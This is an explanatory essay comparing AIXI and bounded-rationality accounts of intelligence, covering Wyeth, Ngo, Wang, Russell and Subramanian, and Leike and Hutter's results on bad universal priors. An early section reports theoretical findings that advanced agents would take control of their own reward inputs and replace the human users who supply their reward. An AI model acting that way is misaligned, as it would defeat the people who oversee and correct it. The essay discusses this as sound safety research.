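### Claims about machines that nobody has built

A complete definition has another use that doesn't depend on anyone approximating it. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) argue in *Exploratory Engineering in AI* that it lets researchers prove things about whole classes of future systems. Safety engineers mostly test existing systems or verify them mathematically, and both methods require a particular system to examine.

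They model their approach on research that works out what the laws of physics permit before anyone can build it. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would fit on the head of a pin, and in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on a smaller area. Turing described what computers could and couldn't do several years before anyone built one. In computer security, Butler Lampson used theoretical models in 1973 to identify the problem of stopping a program from leaking the data it handles, and later researchers worked on that problem.

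For AI, Muehlhauser and Hibbard describe three results:

- Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed in 2011 that several kinds of advanced agents would maximise their reward by taking control of their own inputs. Muehlhauser and Hibbard compare them to the rats in 1950s experiments that kept pressing a lever wired to their brains' reward circuits and stopped eating.
- Daniel Dewey showed that AIXI-like agents will generally find and alter whatever produces their reward. An agent that depends on human users for reward would try to replace them with something more reliable.
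- Hibbard showed in 2012 that an agent can avoid the problem if it has some advance knowledge of its environment and maximises a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, instead of a reward. The formula has to refer to the agent's internal model of the world and not to its raw inputs.

None of these arguments requires the agent's code, because they only involve working out which actions would maximise the agent's objective. People can always change an informal proposal for a safe AI in response to criticism, but AIXI's equation is fixed. *Unbounded analysis* calls AIXI a "watershed moment" for this reason. When someone pointed out that AIXI would seize control of its reward channel, nobody could answer that they had meant something else. Hibbard (2014) extends the approach in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book about unintended AI behaviour.

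Muehlhauser and Hibbard exclude AIXI itself from this kind of research because nothing physically possible could compute it. They rely on computable variants, which assume that the environment contains a finite amount of information, and state that the results don't need infinite computation. That answers the complaint that the results concern an impossible machine, but it is harder to determine which real machines they apply to. The results apply to agents that maximise expected reward. Training a neural network with reward does not guarantee that the finished network chooses its actions by predicting reward, so someone has to show separately that a given system has the right structure.

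### Wyeth's defence

Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematics of AIXI, wants AI safety researchers to use the theory much more. He first presented his defence of AIXI as a rebuttal of nearly every criticism of it, but later called that description a drastic overstatement. He now thinks many of the criticisms are roughly right but too informal to show exactly what goes wrong.

Wyeth argues that even AIXI's critics usually accept it as an excellent model of superintelligence in a restricted setting. If it fails outside that setting, the details of the failure should reveal something about the obstacle. He compares this with complexity theory, where researchers who find that a proof method cannot work often turn that finding into a theorem. AI safety researchers have more often responded to AIXI's faults by starting again with their own mathematical tools, and he worries that the field now has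 too many unconnected frameworks.

Wyeth concedes that AIXI is not a model of an AI that improves itself, and that Solomonoff induction is probably unrealistic as a model of reasoning with limited resources. He still regards AIXI as a useful limiting case, because he doubts that how early superintelligent systems cope with their limits will matter much for their most important properties. One reader objected that a proof about AIXI doesn't automatically hold for its approximations, so each approximation needs further theorems. Wyeth agreed.

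Wyeth considers reward a product of the period in which Hutter designed AIXI, and says that a wide range of other utility functions could replace it. His most important concession is that choosing one that matches human values is about as hard as the whole problem of aligning AI with those values. AIXI does not solve that problem, but it separates it from learning and planning, which the theory covers for any goal somebody supplies.

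This is a real simplification, but the claimed reduction leaves out a major conceptual problem, which is saying what the system should aim for. The formula takes the answer as an input. The separation is also less complete than it sounds. Muehlhauser and Hibbard describe the more general variants of AIXI as maximising a function of their observations and actions. A goal about diamonds is not yet such a function, so someone would first have to work out how to find diamonds in the agent's hypotheses.

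### Realism about rationality

Unbounded analysis assumes that there is an ideal worth finding. Ngo questioned this in his September 2018 essay "Realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the ensuing debate, quotes his definition of the phrase as a mindset in which "reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum has a short, exact equation. An organism's evolutionary fitness has no simple formula because it depends on the organism's whole body, genes and surroundings, although biology makes little sense without the concept. Ngo suspected that intelligence was more like fitness, since it is messy in both brains and neural networks.

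Ngo had already excluded AIXI, a short formula for general intelligence, as a brute-force approach, so he wouldn't accept it as a counterexample to his view. For the same reason, he wouldn't call physics a simple yet powerful description of biology. Every organism obeys the laws of physics, but those laws alone don't explain how a liver works. Hutter similarly compares the AIXI equation to the equations that produce all of chemistry, but draws the opposite conclusion. They disagree about whether a formula must explain how intelligence works or only imply the right behaviour.

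A researcher sympathetic to MIRI replied that intelligence may well resemble fitness, but that this hardly matters, because biologists cannot calculate an animal's fitness from first principles and still would not want to do without the theory of evolution. Ngo then narrowed his claim. He wrote that a theory of intelligence might exist but might not make sense in the limit, just as nobody can say what a perfectly fit organism would be. In that case, it would be better to study how existing intelligence works than to begin with perfect rationality. This narrower claim challenges AIXI more directly, because Hutter defined AIXI as such a limit.

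Others defended realism outright. They argued that nobody expects a short equation for the coastline of Africa, because Africa is one arbitrary continent among many, but a general theory of how planets form continents can be fairly simple. They compared a human brain to Africa, and said a theory of rationality should be simple because it covers all possible minds. A sceptic replied that algorithms do not get simpler as they get better. The schoolbook method for multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. A more complicated method takes about *n*<sup>2.8</sup>, and a much more complicated one about *n*<sup>2.4</sup>. Intelligence could likewise have a simple ideal form but no simple efficient form. The realists answered that mathematicians could still prove simple theorems about how complicated an algorithm must be to reach a given speed.

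Another participant asked how much one can build on an imprecise theory. Logic gates behave almost exactly as theory predicts, so engineers can add many layers of design above them and programmers can ignore the electronics. The theory of evolution supports conclusions that follow closely from it, such as a warning against overusing antibiotics, but not many layers of design. If theories of rationality are as imprecise as the theory of evolution, they can inform people who build AI but cannot serve as a foundation for their designs. Hutter's reduction needs such a foundation because it treats the definition as the specification that every later program approximates.

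Ngo now endorses something close to the realism he once criticised. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform* he argues that agency follows the same principles at every scale, and that technical work on AI alignment can therefore learn from the study of economies, societies and political systems. His hope differs from Hutter's, because AIXI is a theory of a single agent and treats everything else, including other agents, as its environment.

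### The gap between infinite and finite

Even if a simple ideal exists, all the difficulty might lie in getting from unlimited to limited computing. MIRI's principle is sound, but it does not imply that solving a problem with unlimited computing is progress. For any puzzle whose answers are easy to check, trying every answer works if computing is unlimited, but it provides no insight into the puzzle.

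The gap was narrower in chess. Shannon's full search is enormous but finite, and programmers found ways to shorten it without changing its result. With the best-known method, alpha-beta pruning, a program that has found a move guaranteeing at least a draw can drop another move as soon as it finds a reply that wins for the opponent. It doesn't need to look at the other replies, and it will still choose as good a move as the full search would. No such shortcut can reproduce AIXI's choices exactly in every case, because no program can compute them.

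*Unbounded analysis* itself warns that a researcher can simplify away the confusing part of a problem. Its example is an agent that wants to build a successor with the same goals. If the agent can simulate the successor perfectly, it no longer has to work out how to trust a mind it cannot fully predict. The essay treats a paper that was too easy to write as a warning sign. AIXI may simplify away the hard part of intelligence if that part is deciding what to compute, as supporters of bounded optimality believe.

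In a comment under Soares's post, Kaj Sotala objected more specifically that assuming limitless computing can make researchers ask the wrong questions. AIXI has enough computing power to derive everything from a single, most detailed model of the world, which raises the puzzle of what happens to a goal about carbon atoms if the true model contains none. A system with limited resources would never have just one model. It would switch between coarse and detailed ones depending on whether the extra precision was worth the computation, and its designers would have to keep the concept of carbon linked across all of them. Sotala expected that anyone building general AI would have to solve this anyway, and that experiments would be the best way to do it. If he is right, part of the diamond problem comes from MIRI's assumption of limitless computing.

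Another commenter, Jacob Cannell, compared AI to computer graphics, where everything is an approximation, no method is the right one, and people judge new techniques by trying them. Soares replied that the builders of expert systems, which reasoned from large collections of hand-written rules, could have said the same in the 1970s. They would have been wrong, because Judea Pearl and others later worked out a general way to represent uncertain knowledge, which replaced a class of improvised methods. Cannell answered that Pearl's methods had taken over in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were the first to replace expert systems almost everywhere.

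Events since 2015 have favoured Cannell's view of how people would build capable AI. Developers improved neural networks mainly by experiment, and Hutter and Legg now agree that their theory was not the main driver of that progress. One of MIRI's reasons for working on paper has also weakened. *Unbounded analysis* argued that current algorithms were a poor fit for demonstrating the behaviour expected of advanced AI, but according to a note now beside the text, "current" refers to a decade ago and the claim can no longer be made with confidence. This does not refute Soares's narrower point that people can build a system without understanding why it works.

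*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) gives the objection a mathematical form. A universal solver can search for the solution to a new task without any prior learning, but the search may take extremely long. On this account, past data mainly save time, so a definition that ignores running time leaves out much of what learning is for. The paper also shows that the maximum speed-up depends on how much algorithmic information the past data share, a quantity from the same theory as Kolmogorov complexity. Hutter's mathematical tools can therefore help analyse limited machines, even though his definition of the ideal agent ignores their limits.

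## The view that limited resources are part of what intelligence is

MIRI's researchers wanted to define the ideal first and deal with limited computing afterwards. Other researchers object that intelligence consists of coping with too little time, memory and knowledge. If they are right, a theory that starts by assuming unlimited computing leaves out intelligence itself, and approximating the theory later cannot correct this.

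### Adaptation with too little knowledge and time

The computer scientist Pei Wang has defended a strict version of this view since the 1990s. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves it perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has the time and memory to run that procedure. Wang holds that a system needs intelligence when it cannot count on having either.

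"Insufficient" is stricter than "limited". A pocket calculator has very little memory, but enough for every sum it accepts. Wang asks for a system that regularly faces more than it can handle and has to manage the shortage itself. His online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* gives the counterexample of a computer with a full disk, which leaves the user to decide how to make room for a new file. The system must also work in real time, which means that new tasks can arrive at any moment and answers lose value as time passes. An ordinary algorithm that needs three seconds has no answer after two seconds and no better answer after seven. Finally, the system must accept tasks and information of any content, even tasks beyond its present skills or information that contradicts its beliefs.

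For Wang, adaptation means using past experience to prepare for the future within a single lifetime, which excludes biological evolution. A system that adjusts sensibly to its past is still adaptive even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. The Legg-Hutter score, by contrast, measures only results.

On this definition, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, which Wang calls instinct in animals and computation in computers. Instinct is simpler and more efficient than intelligence in a world that hardly changes, and neither works in a completely unpredictable one. Intelligence is worth having when the world changes but is still partly predictable.

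AIXI meets part of this definition, since it starts out ignorant of its environment and changes its behaviour with experience. But it has unlimited computing power, so it never has to decide what to think about, what to forget or when to stop thinking and act. In their 2026 report, Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as an upper bound on machine intelligence, which assumes that real machines get closer to it as they get faster. Wang argues instead that systems with limited and unlimited resources have fundamentally different properties, and that a limited system need not become more like an unlimited one as its resources grow. A faster computer still has to ration its time if people can give it any task they like. On this view, AIXI is a different kind of thing from an intelligent system rather than an extreme case of one.

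Wang also makes a weaker objection, that if the environment is a computable probability distribution, an agent's actions can change its rewards but not the environment. But in Hutter's framework, the environment receives every action as input and can respond differently from then on. If an agent burns down a house, for example, the house can still be gone the next day. The agent cannot change the rule that governs the environment, just as people cannot change the laws of physics.

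Wang based his system NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System) on this definition. NARS assembles small reasoning steps as it goes, rather than following a fixed algorithm for each type of problem. It divides its time among competing tasks according to priorities that it learns from experience. If it gets the same task twice, it may follow different steps and reach a different answer. Wang reports that attention and forgetting result from this division of time and don't have to be programmed separately.

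NARS is evidence that the definition can guide a design, one of Wang's tests of a good definition, but not that the design leads to general intelligence. Wang expects most people to doubt any such principle until they see a system built on it that they recognise as intelligent. The most capable systems of 2026 came from deep learning, which he considered ill suited to learning piece by piece in real time.

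### Whether exhaustive search is intelligent

Wang's position is appealing largely because people do not usually call it intelligent to try every possibility and pick the best, even when this solves the problem perfectly. Wang writes that this is "basically what AIXI does". He adds that every intelligence test he knows of has an explicit or implicit time limit.

A defender of AIXI can reply that its formula determines which action to take, not how to find it. A device that found the same actions by a shortcut would also satisfy the definition. The charge therefore depends on whether intelligence is a matter of what a system does or how it does it.

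In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2011) assumes that two people would never need to exchange more than 10<sup>20</sup> bits before one was convinced that the other was conscious. He then imagines a table that lists every possible conversation up to that length, along with what a certain person would say next in each. A computer could pass the Turing test just by looking up its replies in this table. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but it is finite, so nobody can use computability theory to show that machines cannot converse like people. Anyone who thinks they cannot has to argue about the resources required.

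Many people would deny that the table understands anything. The philosopher John Searle argued that a program could pass the test without understanding. Some of his critics concluded that a compact, fast program giving the same replies as the table would need concepts and an ability to learn and reason, because nothing else could explain how it managed with so little memory and time. On this account, efficiency is a sign of a mind, and perhaps part of what makes one. Aaronson finds the argument extremely interesting but declines to endorse it as a criterion for consciousness.

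The table also supports Hutter's view, though, because someone has to decide what to write in it. Aaronson can fill it with an existing person's replies, but nobody can copy the entries for a driver or scientist better than any who has lived. Hutter's definition is an attempt to specify those entries. Unlimited storage does not specify them, as his first premise implies.

Legg and Hutter considered adding resource limits to their definition and called the idea "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to say that the machines built with it were not intelligent. They also argued that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human for having a smaller brain.

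Wang requires a system to work under a shortage of resources, and the rat and the human both do. The rat is a good objection to measuring intelligence as performance divided by brain size, but Wang does not propose that. A powerful but limited computer is not a counterexample either, since its users could still give it more work than it could finish. The two sides disagree only about a machine with truly unlimited resources. If such a machine cured diseases and proved theorems on request, Wang would have to say that it did so without intelligence, and many people would find that as odd as Legg and Hutter do.

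Wang accepts a similar consequence for ordinary software. AI researchers often complain that once a program solves a problem, people stop regarding the solution as AI. He thinks people are right to do so, because finding a solution takes intelligence but running it afterwards takes only computation.

Crosby and Shevlin (2020) agree with Wang that insufficiency belongs in the definition of intelligence, and they describe AIXI as an extreme version of intelligence that revolves "almost exclusively around task solving". But they want his definition to include some reference to what a system can do, because that would bring it closer to how people speak about animals and experts. The change would also remove a strange feature of his account, that an adaptive system can fail at everything and still count as intelligent.

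### From the best action to the best program

Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, also starts from limited resources but keeps success as the measure of intelligence. With Devika Subramanian he distinguished several standards of rationality, which differ in how they treat the time spent thinking. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define them as follows:

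- A **perfectly rational** agent acts at every moment so as to maximise its expected utility, given what it has observed.
- A **calculatively rational** agent eventually arrives at the choice that would have been right when it began to deliberate.
- A **bounded-optimal** agent runs the program that does best on its particular machine, with the time spent computing counted in the result.

AIXI is perfectly rational relative to the universal prior. According to Russell and Subramanian, most AI theorists aimed for calculative rationality, in which a program eventually finds the right choice, and hoped to speed the program up later. They point out that a calculatively rational chess program chooses the right move but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. An essay on the website Edge notes that deciding to pull a pedestrian out of a car's path is not very useful if the decision takes more than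 a few seconds.

In Hutter's framework, an agent cannot fail by deciding too slowly, because the environment waits for its action in every cycle. In Russell and Subramanian's framework, the machine executes a little of its program in each time step, and until the program reaches a decision, the agent may do nothing while the environment changes.

They write the perfectly rational agent as

$$f_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{f} V(f,\mathbf{E}),$$

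where *f* ranges over all policies, **E** is a set of environments with a probability for each, and *V* is the expected utility. The bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M} V(l,M,\mathbf{E}).$$

Here *M* is the machine and $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run. The maximum now ranges over programs instead of policies. The value of a program depends on the machine, since the same program acts sooner on a faster one. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold about 2<sup>67,000,000</sup> different programs. Because that number is finite, at least one program must be the best.

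Russell and Subramanian illustrate the effect of time with three rules for choosing an action. Slower rules give better answers. Suppose that the slowest rule computes exactly what the ideal agent would do:

| Rule | Running time | Value of its answer | Result if the deadline is 6 seconds | Average result if the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
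| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ideal | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 |

If thinking took no time, the ideal rule would score 0.7. With a deadline of 6 seconds, a machine that tries to compute it scores 0, and even the quick rule does better. When the deadline is random, the ideal rule finishes in time in only 30% of cases, so it averages 0.21. The medium rule averages 0.25, as does running the quick rule first and then the medium one, and no sequence of these rules does better.

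Russell and Subramanian describe a possible repair to the ideal, metalevel rationality, in which the agent chooses its computations as carefully as its actions. They note that choosing the best computation is itself a computation, often a harder one than the original problem. *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017) concludes that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system, because it would have to specify what to do when one cannot calculate what to do. A designer can still ask which program would do best on average across the decisions the system will face.

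This is the most precise form of the case against Hutter's reduction. Limits on computing change the question from which actions are best to which program is best, rather than just making the original question harder. The best program need not resemble a simplified version of the ideal agent. Russell and Subramanian suspect that it often will not, though they call this belief "unproven".

### A guarantee that allows for faster machines

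Exact bounded optimality is fragile, since a slightly faster processor may have a different best program. Computer scientists avoid the same problem when comparing ordinary algorithms by ignoring constant factors. They care whether a sorting method's running time grows with the square of the list's length, but not whether one machine runs it twice as fast as another.

Russell and Subramanian define asymptotic bounded optimality in the same spirit. A program *l* has this property if there is a constant *k* such that, for every rival program *l′* and all environments above some level of complexity,

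$$V^*(l,kM,n,\mathbf{E})\;\geq\;V^*(l',M,n,\mathbf{E}).$$

Here *kM* is the same machine made *k* times faster, *n* measures the complexity of the environment, and *V*\* is the program's worst result among environments of that complexity. In other words, the program needs only a fixed speed-up to do at least as well as any other program. The usual notion of an optimal algorithm is provably a special case, in which only the time taken to reach a correct answer matters.

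They then construct a program that works when its deadline isn't known in advance. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. When it receives a signal that time is up, it acts on that answer.

Suppose a machine runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on seconds, one after another. If it is four times as fast as the original machine, its answer is always at least as good as that of the best program for the actual deadline on the original. Suppose the deadline turns out to be 5 seconds. The program for 8 seconds gives at least as good an answer as any program for 5. Running the programs for 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds takes at most 15 seconds on the original machine, and so less than 4 on the faster one. The same is true for any deadline, because the running times in the doubling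 sequence never add up to more than four times the time available. If the component programs are only asymptotically optimal, the machine has to be more than four times as fast.

They tested the construction on a simulated machine that reads addresses and sends each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. On a processor four times as fast, the universal program sorted more letters, and more accurately, than programs tailored to each arrival rate.

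The theorem gives a fixed bound on the penalty for not knowing the deadline, and no one has such a bound for a typical approximation of AIXI. But it assumes that the best program for each deadline is already available. The designers of a letter-sorting system could choose these programs from a small set of neural networks, but for general intelligence, finding them is the problem that has to be solved.

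### Pruned chess and feasible rivals

Hutter rejected the idea that intelligence and computation are inseparable in his post *Computability in Artificial Intelligence*, and one of his readers defended it in the replies. The reader assumed that AIXI considers only computable worlds because any real AI must run on a computer, and thought it inconsistent to care about computability for that reason but ignore how much computation is needed. Hutter answered that his reason was instead that physics strongly indicates the real world is computable. This removes the inconsistency, because what the world is like is a separate matter from how much an agent can compute.

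The same reader's complaint that approximating AIXI can reduce performance by an uncontrolled amount is harder to answer. Solomonoff's guarantee requires the true environment to be in the mixture, but a practical program has to leave out hypotheses that are too long or too slow to run. If the true environment is one of those left out, the guarantee no longer applies, and nothing in AIXI's definition limits how badly the agent may do.

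Hutter answered with his analogy of pruned chess search, which carries the same risk and still works. The reader granted that approximating an ideal can be useful but doubted that it is the best approach in general. The alternative comes from competitive analysis, in which a researcher chooses a set of strategies and designs an algorithm that provably does nearly as well as the best of them. The set can be realistic, or so large that no feasible algorithm could do this. The reader thought it would be unfair for Hutter to describe the realistic set as an approximation of the larger one, since people reason about the realistic set without referring to the larger one.

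Russell and Subramanian's theorem has this form, since it compares a program with other programs on a real machine, not with the ideal agent. This approach requires someone to choose a set of strategies that is both feasible and worth competing with, because competing with a weak set is easy and proves little. AIXI's definition avoids that choice by including every policy. Another of Hutter's readers was "fairly happy to concede" that Hutter's agents solve the problem of intelligence if one disregards computability and complexity, but still preferred to work towards the universal ideal from below, with richer and richer classes of models that a computer can represent.

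Chess supports Hutter less than he suggests. Minimax determines the value of a move, but a limited player also has to choose which lines of play to examine, and minimax gives no way to do that. Russell notes that a human looks ahead along a few dozen lines at most and rarely considers how to win if the opponent replies with a stupid move. He developed a method that estimates how much each possible computation would improve the final decision and performs the most valuable one first. He reports very good results from using it to control game searches. Minimax still supplies the values that the search estimates, but the skill of allocating thought has to come from elsewhere.

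### Whether bounded optimality only relabels the problem

Critics accuse Hutter of renaming the AI problem without solving it. The same charge applies to Russell, who defines the best program for a machine but does not produce it. Russell and Subramanian jokingly admit that they are "not yet ready to announce the identity" of the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both Russell's and Hutter's formal models as "far from being a blueprint for a solution".

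Russell answers that his definition necessarily has a solution, whereas the objective of perfect rationality is "just a nonstarter". This is a real advantage because a bounded-optimal program can, by definition, run on its machine. Proving that a program is bounded-optimal therefore also proves that a real device will behave well. By contrast, no program can compute AIXI's actions in general.

Existence is a weak requirement, however, as an example from Aaronson shows. In 2011 the largest known prime number was 2<sup>43,112,609</sup> − 1. Mathematicians would not say that they knew "the first prime larger than 2<sup>43,112,609</sup> − 1", even though exactly one number fits that description and a simple program is guaranteed to find it eventually. Aaronson suggests that the difference lies in efficiency. There is a fast method for writing out the digits of the known prime, but nobody has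 a method that provably finds the next one in a comparable time.

The bounded-optimal program is like the unknown prime. If someone can calculate each program's score, a search through the finite list will find the best one, but it would take longer than the universe will last. AIXI's action is even harder to find, because no search is guaranteed to end with it. By Aaronson's standard, Russell has not told us what the best program is, and Hutter has not told us what AIXI would do next.

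Russell's definition also puts no limit on the time that a designer spends finding the program. It counts only the time that the program spends on its decisions. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with pointing out that an efficient program that passes the Turing test might exist but take exponentially long to find. The human brain would then be easy to simulate in principle, but perhaps not with any program that humans could write. In that case, designers would be unable to build a boundedly optimal machine even though one could exist.

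Aaronson's essay also casts doubt on the word "mere" in Hutter's early claim about "(mere) computational questions". Aaronson considers the gap between a fast method and one whose running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem so large that it is a difference in kind, like that between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible book of that length. In 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel asked John von Neumann how quickly a machine could find a proof of at most *n* symbols, if one exists. A machine can do this by trying every possibility, so the problem is conceptually trivial in Hutter's sense, but Gödel saw that a fast method would let machines replace mathematicians in answering yes-or-no questions. His question is a version of what is now called the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Even if only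 computational questions remain, they may include some of the deepest questions about intelligence.

Bounded optimality also needs more input than AIXI, because the designer has to supply the machine, the utility function and the probabilities of the environments. With a tiny machine and an easy task, a program as simple as a thermostat's could be bounded-optimal, though few people would call it intelligent. Russell and Subramanian propose bounded optimality as a goal for AI research, but say the proposal "may, or may not, stand the test of time". Bounded optimality is incomplete as a definition of general intelligence until someone specifies a suitably broad range of environments.

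Hutter's candidate for that range is all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. If we put these into Russell's formula and count delays as actions, the best program is the one with the highest Legg-Hutter score that the machine can achieve. Time-bounded versions of AIXI are attempts in this direction. Legg and Hutter could then call resource limits "superfluous" with some justification, since a limit on the machine restricts which policies are available without changing how the score ranks them. Russell and Hutter therefore disagree less than it first appears, because they can accept the same measure of success and differ only over whether knowing the best agent without resource limits helps anyone find the best one with them.

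Wang disagrees more deeply, because he also rejects Russell's standard. He says that NARS creates its solutions from components, under unpredictable time pressure, rather than selecting a program from a given set. But he grants that every computer ultimately runs an algorithm, so NARS is itself one of the programs in Russell's set and has a score like any other. His objection is stronger as advice to designers, who cannot search the set and may do better by building a system that improvises.

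*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) treats learning mainly as a way to save time. It gives some mathematical support to those who emphasize limited resources, without requiring Wang's definition. François Chollet's measure of intelligence counts a different scarce resource, the experience a system needs to acquire a skill. A machine with unlimited time would gain nothing from saving time, but it could still do badly on Chollet's measure if it needed too much experience.

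## Whether the definition picks out one agent

Even if Hutter is right to define the ideal agent first and deal with limited resources later, his definition has to specify which agent is ideal. Hutter calls AIXI complete, but its prior depends on a reference machine that someone has to choose. The choice would matter little if every machine gave roughly the same agent, but if different machines give agents that behave in opposite ways, the formula doesn't determine which agent is ideal, and no amount of computation can fix that.

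In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) describes what he calls the establishment view among Bayesians, that rationality determines how people should change their beliefs but not which beliefs they should start with. On this view, a prior expresses assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely. Hutter's theory is an exception to this view only if the choice of machine makes little difference.

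### Why the machine matters little for prediction

A universal machine can run any other machine's programs if it first receives an interpreter, much as a computer can run Python programs with an interpreter written in C. Write $K_U(x)$ and $K_V(x)$ for the Kolmogorov complexity of an object *x* on the machines *U* and *V*. Then

$$K_U(x)\;\leq\;K_V(x)+c,$$

where *c* is the length of an interpreter that lets *U* run *V*'s programs. This is the invariance theorem. The constant *c* is the same for every *x*, because the same interpreter works for all programs.

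Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error over an infinite sequence is about 0.35 times the complexity of the source in bits. Switching to a machine that needs a 1,000-bit interpreter therefore raises the bound by at most 347, and the predictions still converge on the true probabilities.

Sterkenburg gives a version that does not assume a true source. It measures each prediction by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that came next. On every sequence, the total loss of a mixture exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most −log *w*, where *w* is that predictor's starting weight. A different machine gives different weights and so raises or lowers this bound, but the excess loss still has a fixed limit.

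A fixed handicap can still be large. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) concede in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that a universal prior can have any distribution over sequences of a given finite length. A bad enough machine could therefore spoil the first million predictions. Sterkenburg adds that for any two of Solomonoff's predictors, there are infinite sequences on which their predictions never come to agree. For data from a computable source, however, experience eventually outweighs the choice of machine.

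### Why it matters for an agent

A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so it finds out when it was wrong, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI provably learns to predict how much reward its own policy will bring, but it may not learn what other actions would have brought. If it wrongly believes that an action is disastrous, it avoids the action and never discovers the mistake.

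Leike and Hutter (2015) proved a series of theorems about this weakness in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, and described their results as "entirely negative". These results are among the most damaging for AIXI, which Hutter invented.

One construction, the indifference prior, is for an agent with two possible actions and a lifetime of *m* cycles. On its reference machine, every program begins with *m* extra bits, one for each cycle. Each bit determines whether the machine swaps the agent's action in that cycle for the other one before running the rest of the program. All swap patterns are the same length, so they have equal weight. Whatever the agent does, the swaps turn its actions into a random sequence, so every policy has the same expected reward.

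In the earlier example, with one cycle left, action L was worth 0.3 and action R was worth 0.2. On the new machine, each environment has an equally weighted copy in which L and R are swapped, so both actions are worth 0.25. AIXI's behaviour then depends entirely on how its designer breaks ties. The trick requires a machine built for one particular lifetime, and it fails if the agent lives longer.

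### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior does not have this limitation and can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, such as always doing nothing. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows the favoured policy. After the first deviation, it gives zero reward forever, which they call hell. They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of *ε*/2, where *ε* is a small positive number. The result is still a universal prior because every computable environment keeps some weight.

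Take *ε* = 0.1. The weights are 0.5 and 0.05, or 0.909 and 0.091 once they are scaled to add up to one. Suppose that expected future reward runs from 0 to 1, and that the agent expects 0.2 from the favoured policy:

| Choice | Punishing environment (weight 0.909) | Ordinary mixture (weight 0.091) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Deviate | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.091 |

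Deviating is worth at most 0.091, even if it earns the highest possible reward in the ordinary mixture, so the agent obeys whenever it expects more than 0.1 from obeying.

Experience doesn't correct the belief, because while the agent obeys, both components give the same probability to everything it observes, and the odds stay at ten to one. The agent can stop obeying only if obeying brings almost no reward for long enough that it has little to lose by disobeying. With *ε* = 0.001, it obeys as long as obeying brings more than a thousandth of the maximum reward.

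The same change of prior can determine every action the agent takes, but it would hardly affect a predictor. Each environment keeps at least a twentieth of its former weight, so Solomonoff's bound on a predictor's total squared error rises by at most about 1.5.

Leike and Hutter apply the result to predicting a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess. A policy that predicts only a third of the bits correctly earns 1/3 on average, well above 0.1, so an AIXI whose prior favours that policy keeps following it, although tossing a coin would earn 1/2. AIXI can likewise get stuck on any slot machine that pays something on average. The one exception they mention is an agent that looks only one cycle ahead, which does succeed at sequence prediction.

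### Ideal on one machine, near the bottom on another

The Legg-Hutter score has the same problem because it uses the same kind of weights. Leike and Hutter show, under the heading "Some AIXIs are Stupid", that AIXI can score close to the minimum when one reference machine defines the score and another defines AIXI. Some computable policy comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score, for example by following a table of the first moves of an agent that minimises reward. A dogmatic prior for that policy produces an AIXI that scores almost as badly.

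One can also keep AIXI fixed and rig the score by choosing a different reference machine. If AIXI's first action is L, the machine can give a weight of 0.9 to an environment where starting with L brings zero reward forever and any other start brings full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.1, while every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.9. On another machine, doing nothing gets nearly the highest score.

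Leike and Hutter proved that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is uniquely optimal under some universal prior, at least in the situations that the policy itself can lead to. Calling an agent "AIXI" therefore rules out no behaviour until someone specifies the universal Turing machine that defines the prior. Hutter says this machine should be "reasonable", and any restriction on behaviour has to come from that qualification.

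AIXI is Pareto optimal whichever universal Turing machine is used, as Hutter proved in 2002, and so is every other policy, as Leike and Hutter later proved. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Suppose, for example, that a rival does better in some environment than an agent that always does nothing. The rival must at some point act differently. Some computable environment leads both agents to that point, then gives full reward forever for doing nothing and zero forever for anything else. The rival does worse there, so it does not do at least as well in every environment.

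AIXI still has the highest expected reward under its own prior, but that is true by definition. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, although they allow that it may serve as a gold standard for AI.

### An agent that stops exploring too soon

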